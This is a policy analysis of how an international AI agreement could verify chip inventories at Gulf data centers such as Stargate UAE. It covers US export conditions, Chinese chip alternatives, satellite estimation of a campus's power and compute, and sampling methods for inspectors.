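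The group's most useful project for a chip inventory may be a modest one to build a cargo-checking system in Panama that would use cryptography to verify sensitive shipments. The State Department invited bids in August and proposed up to $50 million, which could also cover expansion to other countries. At Gulf ports, a similar system might help confirm that declared chips had arrived and that none had left. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

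### Conditions that would help if China joined

Most American conditions on chips for the Gulf have been meant to keep the technology away from China. An agreement that included China would require the Gulf states to show both China and the United States what chips they have, an aim that overlaps only partly with the first.

| Condition | Against diversion to China | In an agreement that includes China |
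|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment | Closes a possible route for spying | No use, and it may reduce Chinese trust in the site |
| Sell stakes in Chinese companies | Weakens business ties | No use |
| Screen out Chinese customers | Limits Chinese access to the chips | Little use, since the agreement would cover every customer |
| Report on chips to the US government | Helps to reveal missing chips | Useful if inspectors from both sides see the reports |
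| Control re-export | Keeps chips in the country | Equally useful, because an inventory has to know where chips go |
| Invest in American data centers | No effect | No use |

An agreement should therefore build on the conditions for re-export control and chip reporting. The UAE could send its reports to a joint inspectorate as well as to Washington with little extra work. No American condition has publicly required a Gulf state to admit inspectors from a third country, make operators keep records of training runs, or cut the power after a violation. License terms are mostly confidential, so private commitments may go further, but China could hardly rely on commitments it hasn't seen.

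Conditions aimed at China also change with American policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the US government's presumption against licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and US officials now decide case by case. Emirati officials could reasonably ask why they should accept strict terms to keep chips from a country that can apply to buy some of them directly.

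Beijing objects to this approach. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and says that a few countries can't define AI governance for everyone. If the UAE first agreed to inspections through Pax Silica, China might see the inspections as an American arrangement and demand a new one.

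### Does Washington still have leverage?

The United States may have already spent its leverage. In the same month as the July rule, Just Security argued that Washington had given away control over compute, perhaps one of its most valuable assets in the coming years, for an unclear return. The UAE made no apparent new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Its reported promise to put G42 under majority American ownership is still unfulfilled.

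The clearest return for the United States is the investment the UAE has promised, which also gives the UAE leverage. An American president who stopped chip exports would risk losing Emirati money for American data centers. Gulf demand for the best chips may also be softening. Just Security observes that most recent Gulf deals apply existing AI to industry or banking. A government that mainly wants to run finished models has less to fear from losing access to the newest chips. Gulf governments also know from the Saudi nuclear negotiations that the United States can drop its conditions if they wait.

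But the United States still has considerable control over the UAE's access to chips. The July rule frees only approved entities from chip licensing, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses, so Just Security's description of the UAE's access as "near-unfettered" goes too far. BIS can set terms each time an entity applies to join the approved list. Just Security also warned that the July rule had removed limits on Chinese remote access, but since November 19 a separate US rule has required licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

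G42 has the most pressing deadline, because its approval ends in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. Only a first batch of chips had reached the company before July. Later hardware provides far more compute per megawatt, so a campus without new deliveries would quickly fall behind. The politics may also change. Just Security called the decision vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington, and Democrats will control Congress from January.

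It seems too late to make the first phase's chips conditional on inspections, but there is still time to do so for the remaining 800 megawatts. Saudi Arabia is the more promising case because Humain still needs licenses and Just Security expects the kingdom to seek the same status as the UAE. Washington could offer that status in return for a declared list of sites and the right to inspect them, though Saudi negotiators would surely object that the UAE got it with fewer conditions.

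### Chinese chips and clouds

A threat to withhold American chips is weaker when the buyer has good alternatives, and the Gulf states already use Chinese computing services. According to Lawfare, the Abu Dhabi government's services platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent Cloud in 2025, and Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a big data platform. For work like this, a Chinese company can replace an American one fairly easily.

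Huawei would struggle to supply enough chips to replace Nvidia's in Stargate UAE. In September 2025, it announced that its Ascend 950 chips, due in 2026, would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about half the speed of an H100. The project's first phase, 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, is equivalent to 253,000 H100s. Matching it would take roughly 500,000 Ascend 950s, compared with 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. That same month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its leading chip at the time, in 2026. The first phase would thus need almost as many chips as Huawei planned to make of that model in a year, and Chinese companies want those chips too. Huawei has offered the Gulf far fewer. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company had approached Emirati and Saudi buyers about older Ascend chips, in quantities of a few thousand.

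Buyers would also take a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That warning would matter to a company like G42, which needs BIS's approval to get its other chips.

The gap may narrow. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028. It would be four times as fast as the 950, or equal to about two H100s. That is close to the speed of the chips in Stargate UAE's first phase, which were due to start running about two years earlier, but Huawei would still have to make enough 970s. Huawei can partly compensate for slower chips by linking more of them together. This uses more electricity, but energy is cheap in the Gulf.

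A scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 has given Gulf buyers another reason to look for other suppliers. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the scandal added to the uncertainty over the Middle East's technology plans. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf's reliance on Nvidia as a huge bet. Just Security sees Emirati investment in a French data center as a way to keep options open outside the American and Chinese systems. This works better for models than for chips, because Nvidia is also a partner in the French project.

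For the next year or two, China probably can't replace American chips in the Gulf at gigawatt scale. If China joined the agreement and refused to supply states that rejected inspections, the UAE would have no large alternative to American chips. If China stayed out, American pressure could lead Gulf states to use Chinese chips for some of their computing, and Washington would not see the sales records for those chips.

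### Chip sales to states that stay out

Most proposals for an AI agreement assume that its members would control exports to everyone else. Scher and colleagues would require approval for chip transfers, which would let members block sales to a state that had not joined. Under Belfield's import ban, the UAE would first have to pass and enforce rules that an international body found adequate.

Older treaties show two ways to restrict trade with nonmembers. The Chemical Weapons Convention immediately banned trade with them in its most dangerous chemicals, and three years later it extended the ban to a second group that includes some industrial chemicals. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly because they would otherwise have lost sales abroad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more lenient and lets members sell nuclear material to a nonmember as long as that particular material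 is under safeguards.

Applied to the Gulf, the nuclear approach would allow chip sales to any campus that admitted inspectors under a site protocol, even if its government had not joined the full agreement. However, the host country could fill its other data centers with chips from elsewhere. A complete ban on sales would put more pressure on the host to open the whole country to inspectors, but it would not affect the chips already there. A sensible compromise would be to sell to inspected sites for a few years, with a published date after which only full members could buy.

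Supplier states have waived such rules when they had enough to gain. In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The rule exempted the nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, the group made an exception for India at the urging of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with India.

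### Threatening a host that serves American companies

The UAE could doubt that the United States would carry out its threat. If four fifths of the 500,000 chips a year go to American companies, most of the damage from a cutoff would fall on them. Humain's loan of up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips suggests a price of very roughly $36,000 per chip. At that price, the American companies' share would be worth almost $15 billion a year. Emirati officials know that OpenAI and Oracle would lobby against a ban that left their data halls in Abu Dhabi half empty.

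But the loss would be smaller than that figure suggests. Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere while demand was high, and OpenAI could install them in Texas if it had the buildings and power. The war has also made the Gulf less attractive. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and a modest insurance premium would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. The threat is more believable if American companies would lose less money by leaving.

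The United States has also withheld chips from the Gulf before, making buyers wait for much of 2023 to 2025 even though Nvidia wanted to sell to them. But delaying a new customer's order is easier than cutting off a working data center with many American customers, which Washington has never done in the Gulf.

A narrower threat, aimed only at the UAE's national company, G42, would be more credible. BIS approves recipients by name, so if the UAE kept inspectors out, BIS could let G42's approval lapse and leave those of American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle in place. This would work badly if G42 owned the chips that OpenAI used, as Epoch AI thinks likely at Stargate UAE, because the penalty would then cut off OpenAI too. It would also be the wrong penalty if the UAE had admitted inspectors and an American operator had exceeded the cap. The United States would then have to punish its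 own company, and no condition on the UAE could make it do so.

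## Finding and measuring Gulf campuses from outside

Analysts can do part of the work of detecting violations at a campus in Abu Dhabi without entering the UAE. Satellite images show a large data center being built over a year or more. Analysts can roughly estimate its power capacity from the size of its cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate its number of chips even more roughly.

### From cleared ground to cooling fans

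The first sign of a new data center is usually cleared land, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch's analysts look for it in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel is ten meters wide, which is sharp enough to show a bulldozed field or a new roof but not to distinguish a data center from a warehouse. For that, the analysts buy images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the substation may be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the UAE.

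The cooling units are the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI's analysts count the units and fans, measure them, and estimate their capacity with a statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

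The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. If a building had 120 chillers of 2 megawatts each and an overhead of 1.2, its computers could use 200 megawatts. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document.

Ordinary optical images need daylight and clear air. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they also work at night and through clouds or dust. They can show new structures and changes between two passes, but not heat. Thermal images show heat, so they could help establish whether a finished building is running. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of about 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar and thermal images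 of data centers as subjects for future research. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones at some sites, but a drone flight over an Emirati campus near an air base would be much harder to arrange.

Documents fill some of the gaps. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit that lists their number and capacity. Tenders and construction contracts can reveal a project's planned size before work starts. Company statements sometimes name the chips, and trade records may show how many entered the country. Any of these sources can be wrong or out of date, so analysts compare them. Epoch AI had six values for the total power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

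Comparing documents with images can also expose a violation that neither would reveal alone. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

### From megawatts to chips

To estimate a site's compute from its power, an analyst has to know or guess which chips it uses. If the company hasn't said, Epoch AI infers the type from the owner's known purchases, assuming about three months between sale and installation. The analysts divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips. They then multiply that number by the chip's speed and divide by the speed of an H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic,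 to get the site's compute in H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI's entry for Stargate UAE doesn't name the chips, but its total for the first 200 megawatts matches 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with a speed of 5 × 10¹⁵:

100,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 253,000 H100-equivalents

The full gigawatt has five times the power but eight times the compute, because the later buildings would get newer chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a report on the American sites, projects most of their compute from power and the trend in chips' energy efficiency. The Emirati total fits 200,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, called Rubin, in the remaining 800 megawatts. Each Rubin chip would use about 4 kilowatts, twice as much as a Blackwell, but perform 3.5 times as many operations. A megawatt of Rubin chips would therefore provide 1.75 times as much compute:

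(200 × 1 + 800 × 1.75) ÷ 200 = 8

If the whole site used Blackwell chips, it would hold 1.26 million H100-equivalents rather than 2.02 million. Export records could show which estimate is closer, and could also help check the projected completion date. Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, but delivering 300,000 chips would take three years at the reported 100,000 a year. Meeting that date would require a larger allowance, or separate ones for G42 and Oracle.

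The same uncertainty affects the first phase. The table shows how much compute "200 megawatts" could mean.

| What the 200 megawatts supplies | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips, with cooling on top of the 200 megawatts | 100,000 | 253,000 |
| Blackwell chips and their cooling | 70,000 | 177,000 |
| Older H100 chips, with cooling on top | 138,000 | 138,000 |
| Rubin chips, with cooling on top | 50,000 | 442,000 |

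The second row's cooling allowance comes from a Stargate site in hot Shackelford County, Texas, where Epoch AI estimates that 1.4 gigawatts of computers will need about 2 gigawatts in total. The H100 row is based on servers that draw up to 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, plus 14 percent for other computing equipment. An analyst who knew the power exactly could still be wrong about the compute by a factor of three.

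Epoch AI gives error ranges for its power estimates. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. The predictions have been between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other sources, but the analysts tuned the model with those values, so it may do worse at new sites. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For an estimate of 200 megawatts, that range is roughly 143 to 280 megawatts, or 181,000 to 354,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are Blackwells.

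Even that range may be too narrow for Stargate UAE, whose cooling type Epoch AI lists as unknown. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### Comparing the forecast with events

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing in Abu Dhabi to June 9, 2025. The first two buildings were still only partly built that November. Epoch forecast that they would be running on December 1, 2026. This is unconfirmed, but it may still be right, because buildings can start operating before anyone announces it.

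The companies' own forecasts of a 2026 start do little to confirm Epoch AI's date, because Epoch AI also uses company statements. Builders typically need 18 to 30 months to take a data center from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Counting from the land clearing, commissioning would fall between December 2026 and December 2027, so Epoch AI's date is at the optimistic end. Work continued during the war, with measures to protect the workers, according to people familiar with the project cited by الاقتصادية.

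The Federation of American Scientists' study of another site, in Ajman, gives good reason to check such forecasts against images. Khazna, which is also developing Stargate UAE, announced the 100-megawatt Ajman data center in October 2024 and said it would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion around late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April, it had also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fit the images much better.

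A single new image could probably show whether Stargate UAE's first two buildings have roofs, cooling and a power connection, and a thermal image might show whether they are running. High-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, a tiny fraction of the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first phase.

### Is the Gulf easy to watch?

Clear skies seem to help with imaging. The Federation of American Scientists followed the Ajman project with eight freely available images taken between May 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's entry for Stargate UAE has only one high-resolution image, but clouds are unlikely to be the reason, since the site is in a desert.

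Construction on open ground is easy to see, but its purpose is not always clear. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards that could have been for any kind of project. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14, the day before the official announcement, shows the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road. There was also a housing development nearby, so even sites in the Gulf may not be isolated.

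An observer's biggest advantage is the size of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. It would cover ten square miles (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*) and at full capacity could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The grid could hardly absorb that without visible new power plants and lines. But the first 200 megawatts would be only about 1 percent of current demand, an increase that weather-driven changes in demand could easily mask. If the UAE replaces the campus with smaller, hardened sites, as Stan describes, the advantage of size will largely disappear.

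The shortage of planning records makes Gulf campuses harder to assess from outside. Epoch AI says that permit publication varies especially widely outside the United States, and that without permits it can't project a site's development as far ahead. Its analysts got a delivery date for the first building in Milam County, Texas, from regulatory filings, but their entry for Abu Dhabi mentions no such filing. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI has put more effort into American sites, which make up most of its database.

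Government control of information also makes Gulf campuses harder to study from outside. During the war, Gulf governments suppressed images of Iranian drone attacks and detained dozens of people, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Opponents of xAI's turbines in Memphis could rely on photographs from a commissioned flight, but anyone who tried to photograph an Emirati data center from the air would risk arrest.

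Shared equipment has caused less trouble so far, at least in public cases. At Ajman, a utility company's power station stands next to the data center, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that a nearby substation may serve something else. Many Gulf districts also share central cooling plants. If a data center bought chilled water from one, the fans would be on another building and would also remove heat from offices and apartments. There is no public evidence that Stargate UAE will be cooled this way, but a verifier should check before counting fans.

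### Satellite images during the 2026 war

American companies delayed and then withheld satellite images of the Gulf during the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. On March 6, Planet Labs said it would delay images of Gulf states under Iranian attack by 96 hours (AFP, *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images*, 2026). Four days later, it extended the delay to two weeks for the Middle East (Arana, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026).

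On April 4, Planet indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so. The restriction covered the Gulf states as well as Iran, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. It applied to images going back to March 9, with exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest, The Jerusalem Post reported. Vantor, the other major American provider, also limited access to parts of the Middle East, but said it was following its own policy and the government had not contacted it.

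It is less clear when the restrictions ended. SatNews (2026) reported on July 5 that Planet had reopened its archive after nearly four months. But on October 6 the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers, in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that the zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images had been in force for six months and had only recently shrunk. *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), Militarnyi's summary of a November opinion piece in The New York Times, describes Planet's access as only partly restored. Planet's broad block therefore lasted about four months, but some restrictions on the region continued into the fall.

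These limits may explain why Epoch AI has no image of Stargate UAE from the spring or summer of 2026, but not why it has none from between November 2025 and the start of the war. It did publish images of all seven American Stargate sites from February to April.

Planet's satellites kept photographing the region during the block, according to SatNews, and the company only withheld the images. A verifier could therefore work out the construction history later. At Ajman, less than five months separated unfinished foundations from a nearly complete steel frame, so a block as long as Planet's could hide an entire stage of construction, though not a whole project. But the first phase could finish a forbidden training run in days, and the evidence could arrive months afterward.

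Buying images from other countries would reduce this risk but not remove it. The free Sentinel-2 images remained available, but they are too coarse for counting cooling fans. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how The Washington Post used Sentinel-2 images to check 109 satellite images published by Iranian media. Kelevitch also notes that by July the European Union's export-control system had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. A former US official quoted by Militarnyi said that Chinese companies quickly offered images of places that American providers had blocked.

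The UAE has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimeters, which the Emirati company Space42 operates. They could image the campus in any weather, but an inspector could not rely on the UAE to supply evidence against itself.

The United States and China would be less affected than an international inspectorate. Both have *national technical means*, the treaty term for satellites and other methods one state uses to watch another without the other's help. In their 1972 agreement on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment. An AI agreement could go further and guarantee inspectors a regular supply of commercial images of declared sites, even in wartime.

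Such a guarantee matters especially for American-run campuses, because the US government would have influence over both the operator and the main Western image companies. US law allows it to restrict American providers of high-resolution images on national security or foreign policy grounds, according to Arab News' *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026). It might soon gain more leverage, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Washington could fairly argue that published images could help Iran choose targets. Giving the images to inspectors in confidence, much as Planet made exceptions for urgent requests, would meet most of that concern.

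### What images cannot show

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute, because they reveal little about the number, type or power use of the chips. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that optical images can't show the chips, but replies that the images are still good evidence of construction and can support broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are fairly compatible. A verifier can tell from an image that the UAE has built a hall for roughly 100 megawatts of computers, but not whether the racks inside are full.

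In images taken before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders are planning. Once the hall is closed, a verifier would have to get the chip type from documents or a visit.

Satellite images also can't show who owns a data center or how it is used. If G42 were sold to American investors, its data centers would look the same from above. Epoch AI often can't establish which AI company uses a data center, or how much of it, because the rental contracts are secret. A photograph of a roof can't distinguish training from inference either, although power readings may give some evidence.

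Small sites are the most serious gap for an inventory. Epoch AI says it may miss data centers below 100 megawatts, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller ones can be inside existing commercial or industrial buildings. Ajman's design has twenty 5-megawatt halls, each of which could hold about 2,500 Blackwell chips. At 30 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed, the chips in one hall would take about ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Remote observation could therefore help a good deal in verifying a high training cap but would be of little use for one that low.

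### How well can observers find hidden data centers?

No published study appears to have tested whether analysts can find data centers whose locations only the study's organizers know. The available evidence comes from ordinary research, in which nobody was trying to hide data centers from the analysts.

Epoch AI has found some data centers in satellite images by starting with a county or a business park. Knowing only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts found cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. The UAE is more than forty times the size of Madison County, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from scratch. It also considers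 automated detection mostly conceptual for now.

Cost would not rule out a search. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price the Federation mentions, one set of paid images would cost about $1.2 million for the whole UAE and $32 million for Saudi Arabia. The highest-resolution images would cost several times more, and someone would still have to work out which of the thousands of large buildings are data centers.

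As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, one of the most thorough public maps of AI data centers, covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones, so this figure isn't a detection rate.

A state could deliberately make a site harder to find. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. It stressed when introducing its data center hub that the massive chillers such equipment needs are hard to hide. Even a data hall inside a mountain must release its heat through vents, cooling units or perhaps pipes to the sea.

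Syria's secret reactor suggests that cooling can be disguised, though. Syria built it in the desert near the Euphrates without a cooling tower and ran its water pipes underground. In 2007 Israel confirmed that the building was a reactor, partly from photographs taken inside it. American, British and French intelligence services watched Iran's enrichment plant in the mountain at Fordow for years before revealing it in 2009. Both discoveries depended on intelligence services, which would share their findings with an AI inspectorate only when it suited them.

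Suppose the UAE dispersed its campus across twelve sites, and observers had an 80 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would have only about a 7 percent chance of finding all twelve, so an inventory based on their search would very likely be incomplete. But if all twelve were undeclared, the observers would almost certainly find at least one, which would be enough to prove a violation. The UAE would have a better chance of hiding a single undeclared site, which the observers would miss 20 percent of the time.

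Export records offer another way to look for hidden chips. If they showed that 150,000 Blackwell chips had entered the UAE, and the only known site had 200 megawatts of power, enough for about 100,000 chips, then about 50,000 would seem to be missing. But with Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the site could hold from 71,000 to 140,000 chips, and some of the remainder might still be in crates. Inspectors would have to count the chips inside before accusing anyone of hiding the rest.

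## Counting the chips inside a campus

An inventory of Stargate UAE would work much like a warehouse ledger. Inspectors would count every chip once, then update the total as chips came and went:

expected chips = last verified count + arrivals − departures

The IAEA keeps similar accounts for nuclear material, but it has to allow for measurement errors and material stuck in pipes. Chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so any difference between the ledger and the chips in the hall needs an explanation.

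### Where the entries come from

Nvidia's *sales records* give a first estimate of how many chips have arrived at a campus, but they help less when Nvidia doesn't sell directly to the operator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips also pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few big distributors and many small resellers. After each sale, the buyer holds the records of where the chips go next.

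*Export and customs filings* show that a shipment crossed a border and list its quantity, sender and recipient. If American and Emirati filings match, the chips probably reached the UAE. But the filings only give a total of past shipments, and the chips could still go from the port to the wrong building.

The *operator's declaration* lists each chip's serial number, building and rack. It can cover chips in storage or under repair, which no outsider would know about, but the operator can leave chips out.

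*Serial-number checks* on site test that declaration, although labels are easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarize, American prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro of sending servers to China and showing inspectors dummies with copied serial-number stickers. Chip labels would also be hard to read at Stargate UAE, because each of Nvidia's GB300 racks holds 72 chips in 18 trays, under metal cooling plates. Inspectors could check the tray labels, then verify the powered-on chips using secret keys stored in the hardware. A dummy server would fail the second check because it has no working chips.

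*Seals and cameras* cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras and jointly monitor the doors through which equipment enters and leaves. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors similarly watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. Technicians would break a rack's seal every time they repaired the rack, so seals are better suited to crates of spare chips. Cameras miss chips that never reach the building, and an operator could try to replace a live feed with AI-generated video. To make that harder, Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another.

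The ledger also needs rules for chips that leave legitimately. At an American supercomputing center with 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a campus with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and if each repair took a month, about 38 chips would be away at any time. A failed chip should stay in the ledger until inspectors or the repair shop confirm its serial number. If the operator resells a chip, the seller's entry should close only when the buyer's opens. If the operator scraps chips, inspectors should watch them being crushed. Scrapping could become the biggest loophole when an operator replaces a whole generation of chips, because 100,000 used chips might leave within a few months, most of them still able to train models.

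### Two sets of books

Imported chips are easier to count than domestic ones because the seller and the buyer each keep records, usually under different governments. If the UAE wanted to hide 20,000 chips, it could alter its customs data and tell a local operator to change its declaration, but Nvidia's accounts would still show the sale. If Huawei designs a chip, a Chinese factory makes it and a Chinese company installs it, one government has authority over all the records and could order the companies to make them match.

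An inspectorate with access to the records of Nvidia's suppliers could notice if Nvidia understated its sales. Each GB300 chip carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 chips need 800,000 stacks from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC also knows how many chips it has made for Nvidia.

The chip seller's records and the operator's declarations are less independent of each other at an American-run site. If Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI or Oracle declares them, China might suspect that Washington could influence both. Emirati customs data and TSMC's production figures would then be more convincing than either company's records.

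### What the July 2026 rule did to the books

Before July, BIS learned from license applications how many advanced chips an exporter was sending to G42 and who would use them. Suppliers of approved recipients no longer file these applications. BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year across all kinds of goods, according to the Federal Register.

Exporters must generally still report shipments of the license-free chips in the Automated Export System (AES), the US government's export database. The rule mentions AES filings only for shipments under a license or the STA exception, neither of which these chips use. But general US trade rules require a filing for nearly all commercial exports worth more than $2,500 per type of product, and one advanced chip costs many times that. Exporters must also keep their contracts, invoices and shipping papers for five years.

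The gap is bigger for chips that never enter the United States. AES covers exports from American territory, so servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi don't appear in it. For those shipments, the license application was probably the U.S. government's best record of the quantity and the buyer. A verifier would now have to ask Nvidia, the server builder or Taiwanese customs.

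| Record or check | Chips under a license | License-free chips for approved entities |
|---|---|---|
| Application with quantity and end users | Yes | No |
| AES filing | If they ship from the United States | If they ship from the United States |
| Exporter's five-year records | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for forbidden users and uses | Yes | Yes |
| Operator's log of chips on site | If the license requires one | No general requirement |

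Exporters still have to check who will use the chips and for what. These checks can stop a forbidden sale, but they don't establish how many chips are on a campus. The headquarters test still applies, and according to the law firm Covington, exporters also need a license if they know the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, adds that companies may not deal in goods when they know of a violation, and that being aware a violation is highly probable counts as knowing.

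STA requires stricter paperwork, including certifications and notifications, but it applies to other goods. For example, Oracle can use it to import thermal cameras for guarding a data center in the UAE. Those cameras might arrive with more documents than the data center's chips.

The buyer's records are the weaker set. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ordinary American record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require them in its Data Center Validated End User program, whose members must also report twice a year. It could have required the same of G42, OpenAI and the other approved companies in the UAE, but the July rule doesn't.

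BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. The rule's only sentence on the post states that BIS works with Emirati authorities to keep smuggling networks from abusing the country's new status. Export control officers generally visit foreign buyers before BIS decides on a license, and again after delivery to check whether the goods are where they should be. When chips need no license, there is no decision to prepare for, but the officer can still visit after delivery. The officer also has to look out for drone parts and machine tools, and could hardly keep a running count of 100,000 chips as well.

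### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip on every visit. Suppose the operator declares N chips, M of them are missing, and inspectors pick n serial numbers at random. Their chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, they need:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, n is about 300 checks, and if 100 are missing, it is about 3,000. The size of the campus matters very little. If 1 percent of a million chips were missing, 300 checks would still be enough.

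The right sample size depends on how much computation the missing chips could do. At 30 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed, 1,000 Blackwell chips would take more than two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than eight days to reach 10²⁴, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Even 100 chips could reach 10²⁴ in eleven weeks. A sample of 300 therefore looks reasonable for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but much too small for a cap of 10²⁴.

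At Stargate UAE, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,389 racks, and the easiest way to divert 1,000 of them would be to take 14 whole racks. A random sample of 300 chips from the full list works no matter which racks the missing chips came from, but inspectors would have to visit about 270 racks. Checking every chip in four racks would be faster and cover almost as many chips, but it would have only a 4 percent chance of finding a gap. If the operator had instead taken one chip from each of 1,000 racks, checking four racks would reveal a gap more than 99 percent of the time.

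When whole racks are missing, inspectors only need to see whether a rack is there. The table shows how much they would need to check to have a 95 percent chance of finding a missing rack.

| Missing | Chips to check, picked from the whole list | Or racks to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 14 racks (1,008 chips) | About 300 | About 270 |
| 2 racks (144 chips) | About 2,060 | About 1,080 |
| 1 rack (72 chips) | About 4,070 | About 1,320 |

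To find a single missing rack, they might as well walk past all 1,389.

The calculation assumes that the operator doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will pick. It covers only chips listed in the ledger. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would also have to choose racks in the hall and look up their chips in the ledger. A listed chip that inspectors can't find may be among the 38 away for repair, so its absence doesn't prove cheating.

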